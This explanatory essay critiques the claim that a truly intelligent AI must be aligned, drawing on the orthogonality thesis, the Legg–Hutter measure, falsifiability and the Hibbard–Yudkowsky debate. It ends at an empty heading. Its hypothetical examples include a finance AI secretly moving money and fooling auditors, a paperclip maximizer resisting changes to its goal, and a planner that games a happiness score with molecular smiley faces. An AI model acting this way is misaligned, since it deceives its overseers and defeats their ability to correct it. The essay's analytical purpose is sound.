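# Defining alignment into intelligence: the argument that a truly intelligent AI could not be misaligned

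## What the argument says and the words it depends on

Many people worry that a very capable AI system might competently pursue something its makers never wanted. Researchers call such a system misaligned, whereas an aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend or, in some writers' usage, what is good. One popular reply is that a machine that behaved so badly would not really be intelligent, so a truly intelligent machine could not be misaligned.

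In the standard example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and starts turning first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Suppose two friends, Maya and Tom, are discussing this machine. Tom says it would be stupid, because nothing intelligent would want only paperclips. Maya points out that it would have to outwit every government on Earth to get that far. Tom replies that a stupid machine couldn't do that, so the machine Bostrom describes couldn't exist.

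Francis Heylighen makes Tom's point in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), writing that maximizing paperclips "can hardly be interpreted as a sign of intelligence, let alone superintelligence", and credits several earlier critics with the same thought. He adds that badly specified goals are a real problem in AI, since systems that learn from rewards do exploit loopholes in them. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General Purpose Intelligence* to oppose the broader view that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, which he calls "a surprisingly common one".

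Tom's argument has five steps:

1. Turning the world into paperclips is stupid.
2. A truly intelligent machine does not do stupid things. **(The meaning of "intelligent" does the work here.)**
3. So a machine that turned the world into paperclips would not be truly intelligent.
4. The machine that people warn about is, by their own description, extremely intelligent.
5. So the machine that people warn about would not turn the world into paperclips.

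The first problem is that "stupid" can describe either a bad choice of means or a bad choice of goals. A man who burns down his house to kill a spider is stupid because he wanted to keep the house. The paperclip machine makes no such mistake, because its plan serves its goal well. Tom can call the machine stupid only because its goal is not worth having. Step 2 therefore rules the machine out only if "intelligent" covers the choice of goals as well as the skill in reaching them.

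In step 4, though, the people giving the warning mean only the skill. If "intelligent" means only skill in both steps, step 2 has no support, because being good at getting things done does not stop anyone from wanting something silly. If the word also includes good judgment about goals in both steps, step 4 is false, because nobody described a machine with that judgment. Tom reaches his conclusion only by changing the meaning of the word between the two steps. His is a pure example of a definitional argument, which is any argument that counts misaligned behaviour as proof of insufficient intelligence.

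### Two senses of "intelligence"

In the capability sense, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many settings, whatever the goals are. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, arrived at this sense by looking for what psychologists' definitions had in common. Robert Sternberg, for example, defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants out of life, and noted that one person wants good grades while another wants to be a great basketball player. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, put "judgement, otherwise called good sense" at the centre. This sounds closer to Tom, but Binet also described it as practical sense and the faculty of adapting to circumstances. In Legg and Hutter's summary, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments",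 and they explicitly leave the goal open.

The inclusive sense builds good values, judgment or wisdom into intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, is a clear example. It contrasts the functional sense common in AI, where a system counts as intelligent if it produces the right responses, with intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which "reflects an orientation toward the True and the Good". By that standard, a paperclip maximizer is not intelligent in the full sense, however well it plans, and neither is any other AI system. The note grants that AI performs sophisticated tasks and denies that it thinks, but still raises questions of human safety.

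The inclusive sense of the word has a long history, and people who use it are not making a mistake, but it does not tell them what the machine can do. Some writers convey the same idea by giving the extra ingredient its own name. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, distinguishes the two: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." The paper also observes that most working definitions of artificial general intelligence are claims about capability and leave the system's goals open. Tom could say that the paperclip machine has plenty of intelligence and no wisdom, or that it has no intelligence and plenty of something else, and the machine would keep making paperclips under either description.

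The choice of word changes what sounds believable. In an earlier draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes the same machines as "rational beings" and as "superefficient algorithms". It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. "Rational being" makes people think of a thoughtful person, while "algorithm" makes them think of a chess program, and few people expect a chess program to start caring about world hunger once it plays well enough. Armstrong would have liked to replace "intelligence" with "efficiency" for this reason, and kept the old word only because everybody uses it.

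### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter also turned the capability sense into a formula, which makes it easy to check what the definition includes. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1; the agent replies with an action; and so on. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is then

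Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a factory. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could in principle calculate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
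- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but an intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would switch. The full measure adds up performance over infinitely many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score, since chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Nobody can calculate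 Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition, with practical tests to come later.

The goal enters this formula only through what the environment rewards. Suppose two environments have descriptions of 10 bits each, which is unrealistically short, so that both have a weight of 1/1,024. One rewards the agent for curing patients, and the other rewards it for turning a town into paperclips. An agent that expects to collect 0.9 in each adds 1.8/1,024 to its score. An agent that does just as well at curing patients but refuses to turn the town into paperclips adds 0.9/1,024, half as much. By this measure the agent that refuses is *less* intelligent, because the formula has no term for whether the rewarded outcome is good.

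Legg and Hutter's agents always pursue the reward that the environment gives them, whereas Bostrom's machine pursues paperclips for their own sake. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this awkwardness and say that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets what happens and issues the rewards. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience. If it were separate, someone could change the goal without changing the agent's skill.

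*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses behind the weights. Different weights would change the ranking of agents, but the sum would still include no judgment about their goals. Richard Loosemore, one of the critics Heylighen credits, objects to the definition itself. For someone worried about control, leaving out judgments about goals is an advantage. Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much higher Legg–Hutter intelligence will typically get its way; this holds whether its goal is good or bad.

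### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard account of how far goals can vary independently of intelligence in the capability sense, and called it the orthogonality thesis. On this thesis, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a "normatively thicker" sense that includes standards for goals.

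Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes this plausible with a thought experiment. If aliens offered humanity enormous wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty planning how to make a great many. They would ask which policy yields the most paperclips, and they would remember to eat, do research and keep the power on. An agent that simply wants paperclips can ask the same factual questions without being paid. Yudkowsky defends a strong form of the thesis, in which such an agent needs no distortion or defect in its thinking and faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He intends this as a claim about how minds can work, which could turn out to be wrong, and not as something true by definition.

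"The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false," Armstrong writes, even though he goes on to defend a version of it. His exceptions are these:

- *Goals about the agent's own intelligence.* An agent that wants to be much less capable will not stay capable for long, and it is hard to see how it became capable in the first place. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less capable. Bostrom had already noted the case of a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid.
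- *Goals that move out of reach as the agent improves.* Armstrong's example involves Gödel statements, which are true statements that a given formal reasoner cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become.
- *Goals too complicated to use.* If writing down the goal takes five planets' worth of material, or checking it takes twenty years, the agent cannot function.

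Bostrom adds a limit at low levels of intelligence, since a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal.

Armstrong's restricted thesis, which excludes these cases, is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He argues that anyone who denies it would have to name a goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a strongly motivated human society spent a million years and huge resources trying to build an agent with that goal. The exceptions do not help Tom, because "Make as many paperclips as possible" is a short goal that does not mention the agent's intelligence.

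The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and it gives no reason to think that misalignment is likely. Yudkowsky stresses that the space of possible designs includes both AI systems that make paperclips and AI systems that are nice. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong says that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. An argument that AI is dangerous therefore needs more premises. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out some of these separately, including the claims that it is hard to give an AI system the values its makers want and that a superhuman system seeking power would threaten catastrophe. Someone can accept orthogonality and doubt either of these claims, but both would be irrelevant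 if Tom's argument worked.

### Three claims in the same words

"A truly intelligent AI would be aligned" can express at least three different claims, and people slide between them without noticing.

The definitional claim is that alignment is part of what "intelligence" means, much as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. No machine could be a counterexample, since a misaligned machine would not qualify as intelligent. The claim is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Highly capable machines with terrible goals may well exist, but they would not count as intelligent under this definition.

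The causal claim is that becoming more capable makes a machine's goals better. This is a claim about how minds develop, so evidence can bear on it. Heylighen makes an argument of this type alongside his remark about paperclips. Any agent in the real world faces the frame problem, which is that there are far too many facts and possible consequences to examine, so it needs some way to pick out the ones that matter. He argues that values do this, and that a mind that tried to keep its intelligence separate from its values would be overwhelmed by possibilities. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. If Heylighen is right about the frame problem, a capable mind needs a rich set of values, but those values need not be good, since a skilled swindler also knows what to pay attention to. The hope that a model's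 values will be good depends on what the training text contains and what the model does with it. Heylighen himself describes getting these models to apply the ethical values they have learned as the real challenge of alignment.

Armstrong's draft distinguishes "incompleteness", the idea that no human-designed superintelligence could have certain goals, from "convergence", the much stronger idea that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute orthogonality, but it would not be reassuring, because the dangerous goals might be among those that remain possible. A causal claim that offers Tom's kind of reassurance has to establish convergence on *good* goals.

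The last claim is the statistical one, that capability and alignment are correlated in the systems developers actually build. This could be true even if neither causes the other. A company with more money and better engineers might train a more capable model and also work harder to correct its behaviour, and the correlation would then last only as long as the company kept up that work. The statistical claim is compatible with orthogonality, and so is a modest causal claim that capability usually, but not always, improves goals.

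Defenders of Tom's conclusion usually argue that real intelligence brings with it real understanding, true rationality or knowledge of moral truth. Some say that a machine that truly understood its instructions would know that a person asking for paperclips did not want the whole world turned into them. Others say that a truly rational machine would see that a pointless or harmful goal is not worth pursuing, and would drop it. Still others say that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. This last argument assumes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks (moral realism) and that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it (motivational internalism).

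## How a definition can make a claim immune to evidence

Tom has so far been arguing about a machine that nobody has built. Now suppose a real company puts an AI system in charge of its finances, the system does the job brilliantly for a year, and then an auditor discovers that it has been moving money into a project of its own. Maya says the system was highly intelligent and misaligned. Tom replies that it can't have been truly intelligent. He can give this reply about any system, however skilled or harmful it was, and whether his argument is about understanding, rationality or moral truth.

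Among philosophers, Antony Flew explained what a speaker loses by giving replies of this kind, Charles Stevenson explained why they persuade people anyway, and Karl Popper worked out rules for telling an honest change of definition from an evasion.

### Flew's Scotsman

In *Thinking about Thinking*, Flew (1975) imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads in his Sunday paper about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about an even worse case in Aberdeen. Flew says he ought to withdraw his claim or weaken it to one about most or some Scots. Instead he says, "No true Scotsman would do such a thing!"

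His original claim was about the inhabitants of Scotland, and one newspaper story refuted it, but no story could refute the new claim because anyone who does such a thing no longer counts as a true Scotsman. The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* gives a simpler example. "All swans are white" is an interesting claim about birds, but it is false. "All true swans are white" amounts to saying that all white swans are white, which is true but uninformative.

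*Defining the No True Scotsman Fallacy* (jdowd, 2011) points out that redefining a word is not an inference, so the Scotsman has not, strictly speaking, reasoned badly. But Flew warns, in a 1984 dictionary entry that jdowd quotes, that the Scotsman may persuade himself and others that his original claim has survived. He might then feel safe walking home through Aberdeen at night, believing that no true Scotsman would attack him.

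If Tom first said that highly capable machines would behave well, and redefined "intelligent" only after the auditor's report, he did what the Scotsman did. But he may have meant the inclusive sense all along. In that case his claim hasn't changed, and a different argument of Flew's applies.

In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), Flew tells a story about two explorers who find a clearing of flowers and weeds in the jungle. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but never detect anyone. The believer says the gardener is invisible, has no scent and cannot feel electric shocks. The sceptic finally asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew argues that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a statement that denies nothing asserts nothing. "A thousand qualifications" can empty a bold hypothesis of content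 without the person who holds it noticing. He therefore recommends asking people what would make them give up their claim.

Maya can ask Tom what a truly intelligent but misaligned machine would look like. If he answers that there could be no such thing, no matter what machines do, she learns nothing about machines from his claim. Flew was writing about religion, and the philosopher R. M. Hare replied that religious utterances express a general attitude to the world and are not statements of fact. Tom could likewise say that he is only expressing his view of what deserves to be called intelligence. He is entitled to that view, but he can't then use it to predict what an AI system will do.

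### Why the word persuades people

Flew's account doesn't explain why anyone would find comfort in a statement with so little content. Stevenson's explanation, in a 1938 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values*, is that many words carry feelings as well as a description, and that the feelings remain when the description changes. He calls a definition persuasive if it changes a familiar word's description but not its emotional force, and so serves to redirect people's attitudes.

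Stevenson illustrates this with an invented community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, so the word became a compliment. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity insisted that sensitivity was the "true meaning" of culture. Nobody had used the word in quite that sense, but people who accepted it transferred their admiration from the well-read to the sensitive. Stevenson says that "real" and "true" often signal a persuasive definition, because people usually accept what they think is true.

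People also associate low intelligence with being easy to fool and easy to stop. When Tom says that the finance system was not truly intelligent, he means that it had bad goals, but his listeners may picture a clumsy machine that any competent auditor would catch. The system fooled its auditors for a year, and redefining "intelligent" does not make it any easier to catch.

Stevenson did not think persuasive definitions were always dishonest. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" were partly pointing out real differences between his work and that of Shakespeare or Milton. A person who denies that the finance system is intelligent may likewise be pointing out that it lacks something valuable. Stevenson suggests that a speaker who cares only about the distinction will happily accept another word for it. Tom could say "wise" or "decent". If he insists on "intelligent",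 he probably wants the associations that come with the word.

Maya may also be using a definition to persuade. CNRS's *Definition (4)* discusses another of Stevenson's examples, in which A says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he has little education, and B replies that the friend has a deeper culture because he is imaginative and original. Stevenson treats B as the persuader, but A is using a definition to influence B just as much. A's definition is merely the traditional one. Maya's word "superintelligent" also carries feeling, and it may frighten people more than "very good at planning" would. Both she and her opponent could avoid the problem by saying what the machine can do and what it is trying to do, in words that carry as little feeling as possible.

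### Popper's rules

Popper wanted to know what separates a scientific theory from one that nobody could refute. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he concedes that a determined defender can save any theory from any observation. The defender can add a special assumption to cover the awkward case, change the definitions, accuse the experimenter of incompetence or lying, or say that a cleverer theorist will one day explain everything. Popper calls these conventionalist stratagems, after the philosophers who regarded the laws of nature as conventions.

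Popper therefore says that nobody can tell from a theory's wording whether it is a claim about the world or a definition in disguise. For example, a person could mean "A truly intelligent AI would be aligned" either way. How people treat the sentence when the evidence goes against it shows which one it is. Popper's remedy is to decide in advance not to use the stratagems.

He allows people to change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then treat the result as a new theory and test it from the beginning, and they must not change a word's usage secretly. Suppose Tom used to support his claim by pointing to 50 highly capable systems that had behaved well. Once he redefines "intelligent", he can't simply count those 50 as support for the new claim. He has to find out which of them are intelligent in the new sense, using some test other than whether they behaved well.

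Popper also says that a good special assumption makes the theory rule out more than it did before. Tom's reply that the finance system "wasn't truly intelligent" fails this test because it rules out nothing new. He could instead say that the system misbehaved because its training data were full of fraud, and that equally capable systems trained on clean data will not steal. This would still excuse the one bad case, but a system that stole despite clean training data would now count against him.

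### One hundred systems

Changing the definition of intelligence can hide failures of alignment. Suppose engineers test 100 AI systems and find all of them highly capable. Over the next year, 10 of them cause harm by competently pursuing something nobody asked for, and the other 90 do what their users want. In the capability sense, all 100 are intelligent and 90% of them are aligned. In the inclusive sense, the 10 harmful systems no longer count as intelligent, so Tom can report that 100% of the intelligent systems are aligned.

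Tom could have written that report before the year began, because no outcome could have produced a counterexample. If 40 systems had caused harm, the score would have been 60 out of 60, and if 99 had, it would have been 1 out of 1. If all 100 had, there would have been no truly intelligent systems to score. Reclassifying the 10 harmful systems didn't reduce the damage they did. A company that picks one of the 100 systems at random has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a harmful one, whichever definition of intelligence it uses.

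The company could protect itself by choosing only truly intelligent systems if it could recognise them beforehand, but under Tom's definition it has to wait and see how they behave. The Fallacy Files finds the same difficulty in the handbook of Alcoholics Anonymous, according to which no real alcoholic ever regains control over drinking. If that is true by definition, nobody can be sure that a problem drinker is an alcoholic until he is dead, because he might still learn to drink in moderation, which would prove he never was one. Similarly, a system that has worked faultlessly for ten years could still steal something tomorrow, and Tom would have to say that it had never been intelligent.

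Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the loss precise. For two competing hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, it can take this form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × P(observation | H₁) / P(observation | H₂)

Here "odds" means the probability of H₁ divided by the probability of H₂, and P(observation | H₁) is how probable the observation would be if H₁ were true. An observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

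Under hypothesis H₁, high capability makes misalignment rare, and each highly capable system has a 1% chance of being misaligned. Under H₂, the chance is 10%. Maya and Tom start by thinking these hypotheses equally likely, so the odds of H₁ to H₂ are 1 to 1. They pick one of the 100 systems at random and find that it is misaligned. This result is ten times as probable under H₂ as under H₁, so the odds move to 1 to 10, and the probability of H₁ falls from 50% to about 9%. If they check all 100 and find 10 misaligned, the odds against H₁ reach about 1.9 million to 1, assuming the systems behave independently of each other.

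Now suppose Maya and Tom use Tom's definition and record a different observation, that every truly intelligent system was aligned. The probability of this observation is 1 whether H₁ or H₂ is true, because the definition guarantees it. The fraction is therefore 1/1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Maya and Tom have learned nothing about which hypothesis is right, because the observation was equally probable under both.

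Tom can recover the lost information by counting the systems he removed from his list. Ten highly capable systems that he classed as not truly intelligent are the same ten he would otherwise have classed as misaligned, so they provide the same evidence.

### The substitution test

In conversation, people seldom say which definition of "intelligent" they are using. A simple way to find out is to replace the word with a description of something the machine can do, and then ask whether the sentence still needs evidence. "A truly intelligent AI would be aligned" becomes "An AI that can outwit every government on Earth would be aligned," which isn't true by definition. If Tom still believes it, perhaps with good reason, he is making a causal or statistical claim, and he and Maya can start looking at the evidence. If he says he never meant anything so bold, his original sentence has no bearing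 on the machine that worries her.

The description must leave out the machine's goals. If Tom substitutes "able to see what is worth doing and do it", he is still requiring good values, only in different words. "Able to run a hospital well" is borderline, because running a hospital well partly means caring what happens to the patients. "Able to keep the beds full, the bills paid and the staff on duty" would be better, since a machine could do these things for a bad reason.

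The test works because people still need a word for capability after someone has redefined "intelligent". Stevenson set a similar condition for definitions of "good" in *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). He wrote that people who have understood a definition must be able to say everything they want to say with the word in its new sense, without ever needing the old one. The inclusive sense of "intelligent" fails this condition for anyone who worries about control. Maya can agree to Tom's usage, but she will still want to ask whether a machine "capable" enough to outwit governments will do what people want.

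### Morari's essay

Real arguments are usually harder to classify than Tom's because they mix definitions with claims about how minds work. Morari's essay *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (2026) is a good example because he expects to be accused of arguing by definition and responds to the accusation. The essay's subtitle calls the paperclip maximizer "a logical contradiction".

Morari begins with a definition that Legg and Hutter could probably accept. Intelligence, he says, is the capacity of a goal-directed system to pursue its goals effectively by adapting its actions in complex environments. He then argues as follows:

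1. To control the world, a system needs an accurate internal picture of it.
2. An accurate picture of the world includes the system itself and the things that it depends on.
3. A system with such a picture will work out that destroying what it depends on would defeat its own goals. It will therefore be concerned for the systems around it, and Morari calls this concern "ethical cognition".
4. A system that knows this but does not act accordingly is "not fully intelligent", because intelligence consists in turning knowledge into action.
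5. The system will always depend on something outside itself. Weather, turbulence and ecology are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step, so no system can fully control or replace them.
6. A system managing a whole planet has to break its goal into smaller ones. These will conflict, and settling the conflicts takes mechanisms that Morari considers functionally equivalent to ethics.

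He concludes that anything powerful enough to reshape the world would have ethics built into it.

He answers the charge that he picked a definition that guarantees his conclusion by saying he is only "completing the definition" his opponents already use. He says they describe a machine that takes control of the world but never ask what kind of mind could do that. He wants an engineering account of how a machine could take control without the kind of mind he describes, and notes that nobody has offered a design for the paperclip maximizer.

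It is reasonable to ask what world-scale control requires, but the answer does not complete a definition. An engineer in 1930 might have argued that fast aircraft need propellers. That was a claim about what flight requires, and the jet engine proved it false. If the engineer had made propellers part of the meaning of "aircraft", jets could not have proved him wrong, but they would still have flown. If Morari has discovered what world-scale control requires, then the paperclip maximizer is at most impossible to build, like a perpetual motion machine, and his argument is only as strong as his evidence about minds. He can call the maximizer a *logical* contradiction only if he includes those requirements in his definition of intelligence.

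Several of his steps really are claims about what control requires. To control the world, a system probably needs a detailed model of it that includes the system itself, and it may always depend on its surroundings. People who worry about the paperclip maximizer can accept all of this, because they never assumed that it would overlook its dependence on things like electricity.

The third step introduces the definition with the words "ethical cognition". Morari has argued that a capable system will look after the things it needs, which he himself calls "accurate self-interested reasoning". A cattle farmer looks after his herd with great care and then sends it to the slaughterhouse. The paperclip machine would have reason to protect its mines and power stations, and to protect people for as long as it needed them as workers there. Once it had robots for that work, it would correctly conclude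 that it no longer needed the people. Calling its prudence "ethical" is a persuasive definition in Stevenson's sense, because readers will still think of kindness and fairness when they see the word.

His argument about conflicting subgoals has the same weakness. Suppose the machine's mines and power stations both need the same trucks. The machine can decide which gets them by working out which choice will lead to more paperclips. That would settle the conflict without giving any weight to human beings.

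Morari's step about knowing and acting is nearly right. His example is the smoker who knows that smoking kills and smokes anyway. He considers this a lack of intelligence, since one part of the smoker has the knowledge and another controls the hand with the cigarette. If the smoker wants a long life, this is fair even if intelligence means capability, because he is failing at his own goal. The paperclip machine knows that its plan will kill people, but their deaths don't conflict with its goals. To say that it fails to act "accordingly", Morari has to assume that knowing a plan will kill people requires sparing them, whatever the machine's goals are, and his opening definition does not include this assumption.

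Under the substitution test, this step becomes "A system that can outmanoeuvre all of humanity will act on what it knows about ethics." That claim needs evidence. Morari points out that people's moral concern has spread over the centuries from the tribe to the nation, the species and beyond, and that no country has used nuclear weapons in conflict since 1945. He also argues that ruthless chief executives who understand people well and exploit them eventually wreck their organisations, and he cites Enron, WeWork and Theranos. Those three companies are famous because they collapsed, so a fair test would also have to count the ruthless executives who retired rich. Someone could do that count, so the claim is open to evidence, as it should be.

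Morari admits that the spread of moral concern goes along with material abundance and particular cultural traditions as well as with intelligence, and that the twentieth century combined the most knowledge with the worst atrocities. He explains the atrocities as failures of integration, where people had knowledge and did not act on it, but says that one must handle this explanation carefully "to avoid unfalsifiability". He therefore claims only that more integration tends to narrow the gap between what a system knows about ethics and what it does. Flew recommended this kind of retreat to the Scotsman. Testing this weaker claim would require a way to measure integration without looking at whether the system behaves well. The weaker claim also no longer supports the contradiction asserted in the subtitle, because a tendency allows exceptions.

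Even a reader who accepted every step of the argument would get little reassurance from it. Morari grants that systems on the way to full integration pose a real risk, and that a superintelligence with better ethics than ours might make wise decisions that people would experience as catastrophic. On his view, a fully intelligent and fully ethical machine could still do to humanity what Maya fears.

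### When a definition is legitimate

People often change definitions for good reasons. Many people used to call whales fish, and biologists now say that they are not. This isn't the Scotsman's trick, because whales breathe air, have warm blood and feed their young on milk, and these traits occur together because whales descend from land mammals. The classification also helps biologists make predictions. If they see an unfamiliar sea creature suckling its young, they can be confident that it has lungs without examining its insides.

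A definition that groups traits together deserves this kind of trust when people fix it before they look at the disputed cases and can show that the traits occur together for a causal reason. CNRS argues that drawing up a definition and applying it to a particular case should be separate jobs. A persuasive definition combines them, because its author already knows whom it has to let in or keep out. Morari keeps the two jobs separate in one place. Evolution has transformed the planet without any ethics, and he excludes it because it has no internal picture of the world. He had already required such a picture for reasons unconnected with ethics, so the exclusion is fair.

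Aberdein (1997) argues in *Persuasive Definition* that anyone who redefines a word should also make clear which theory the new meaning comes from and give a reason for attaching it to the disputed word instead of using a new one. When followers of Copernicus redefined "planet" as a body that goes around the sun, their opponents could have complained that they had changed the subject. The Copernicans could have answered by pointing to the planets, which were the same ones as before. Aberdein also warns against excusing a redefinition because the word was already ambiguous, since the person redefining it may have created the ambiguity. Richard Loosemore claims to have independent grounds, of the kind Aberdein requires, for denying that certain badly behaved machines would be superintelligent, and his argument needs an answer on its merits.

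Whether a definition is fair also depends on what people use it for. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, argues from context that the Scotsman's move is not always a fallacy, for instance in a conversation that is already about classification. Love of All Wisdom (2014) gives an example from the Dhammapada, an early Buddhist text that criticises the hereditary priests of its day. The text says that truth and love for all living things make a man a brahmin, not birth or matted hair. This is open moral criticism and misleads nobody. But a traveller would be making a mistake if he concluded from the verse that he could safely leave his purse with anyone born a brahmin. People make the same mistake when they define good values into intelligence and then feel safer about the systems that companies are building.

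The capability sense has to meet the same conditions. Putting chess, planning and persuasion under one word is useful only to the extent that a system good at one tends to be good at the others. Some critics also complain of unfalsifiable claims in the case for AI risk, so Tom's side is not the only one to face that complaint.

To justify his definition, Tom would have to write down, before anyone watched the 100 systems at work, what he means by good judgment and how to test for it. One test might be whether a system notices that an instruction would have side effects its user would hate. Suppose that 60 of the systems pass, and that over the following year 1 of those 60 (about 2%) causes harm, compared with 9 of the 40 that failed (22.5%). A company choosing a system would then have good reason to use the test. But Tom could no longer say that intelligent systems never cause harm, because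 one of the systems he called intelligent did. He would also need to find out why the test works. If the process that notices side effects also restrains the system when it acts, the result may well hold for the next generation of machines. If the two are only correlated, it might not.

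## The claim that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant

A better argument than calling bad goals stupid is that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant. Suppose someone tells a very powerful machine to make everyone happy, and it prepares to put the whole population on a drug drip. Proponents argue that any child would know the person didn't mean that. They say a machine that could overpower humanity would have to understand people at least as well as a child does, so it would know this too and would never go through with the plan.

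This is a claim about what capable machines are like, so Tom is no longer arguing purely by definition. He is partly right, because a machine that could outwit every government would almost certainly know what Maya meant. But he still has to show that it would do what she meant, and people who make this argument often skip that step.

### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for making superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded the complex machines and unhappiness punished them. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough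 power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to suppose that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that people imagine the machine reading its code, spotting the mistake and handing the code back. There is no separate reader to do this, because "The AI *is* the code." He also said that people measure stupidity by how far an outcome is from what they wanted, a measure the machine doesn't use.

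Suppose the machine has two parts, a recogniser that scores how happy things look and a planner that works out how to raise the total score. The recogniser gives a smiling person 0.98 and a molecular smiley face 0.90. Eight billion smiling people add up to 7.84 billion, while a trillion smileys add up to 900 billion. The planner can know that smileys aren't people, and probably has to, since manufacturing smileys is a different job from cheering people up. But its task is to raise the total score, and the smileys raise it more.

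Yudkowsky doubted that training the recogniser better would work. At first the machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has a chance to teach it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh anyone's frowns. In a later paper he added that even a machine with a perfect recogniser, which could easily tell people from pictures, would aim to fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

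By then Hibbard had moved on to a design in which the recogniser keeps learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. This would catch some mistakes, because people could object to the first batch of smileys, but only for as long as they were able to object and the machine still counted them as the people to ask. In the next email, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. Hibbard also challenged anyone who disagreed to show why reinforcement learning must fail at friendliness if it could succeed at intelligence. People were still arguing about this in 2023.

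### The singularity paradox

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named this puzzle the Singularity Paradox. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he states it like this: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." His example is a machine ordered to "make all people happy". It could obey by killing everybody, since no unhappy people would be left. It could also lobotomise everyone, use plastic surgery to fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily mixture of cocaine, Ecstasy and other drugs. It would pick whichever method was fastest or cheapest. Yampolskiy says such a machine clearly lacks common sense, but he doesn't dismiss the danger and goes on to review ways of dealing with it.

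Knowing what someone meant is different from acting on it, but people with common sense usually do both, so we use one phrase for both. A good tax adviser knows exactly what Parliament meant by a rule, which helps her spot the places where the wording fails to say it. She then tells her client to use those gaps.

Yampolskiy's machine could be like the tax adviser. It would know that Maya wanted people to be healthy, loved and entertained, but it would still choose the drugs because they satisfied the order as written. If "lacks common sense" means only that the machine doesn't do what Maya would expect, a superintelligent machine can lack common sense without paradox.

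### Loosemore's nanny

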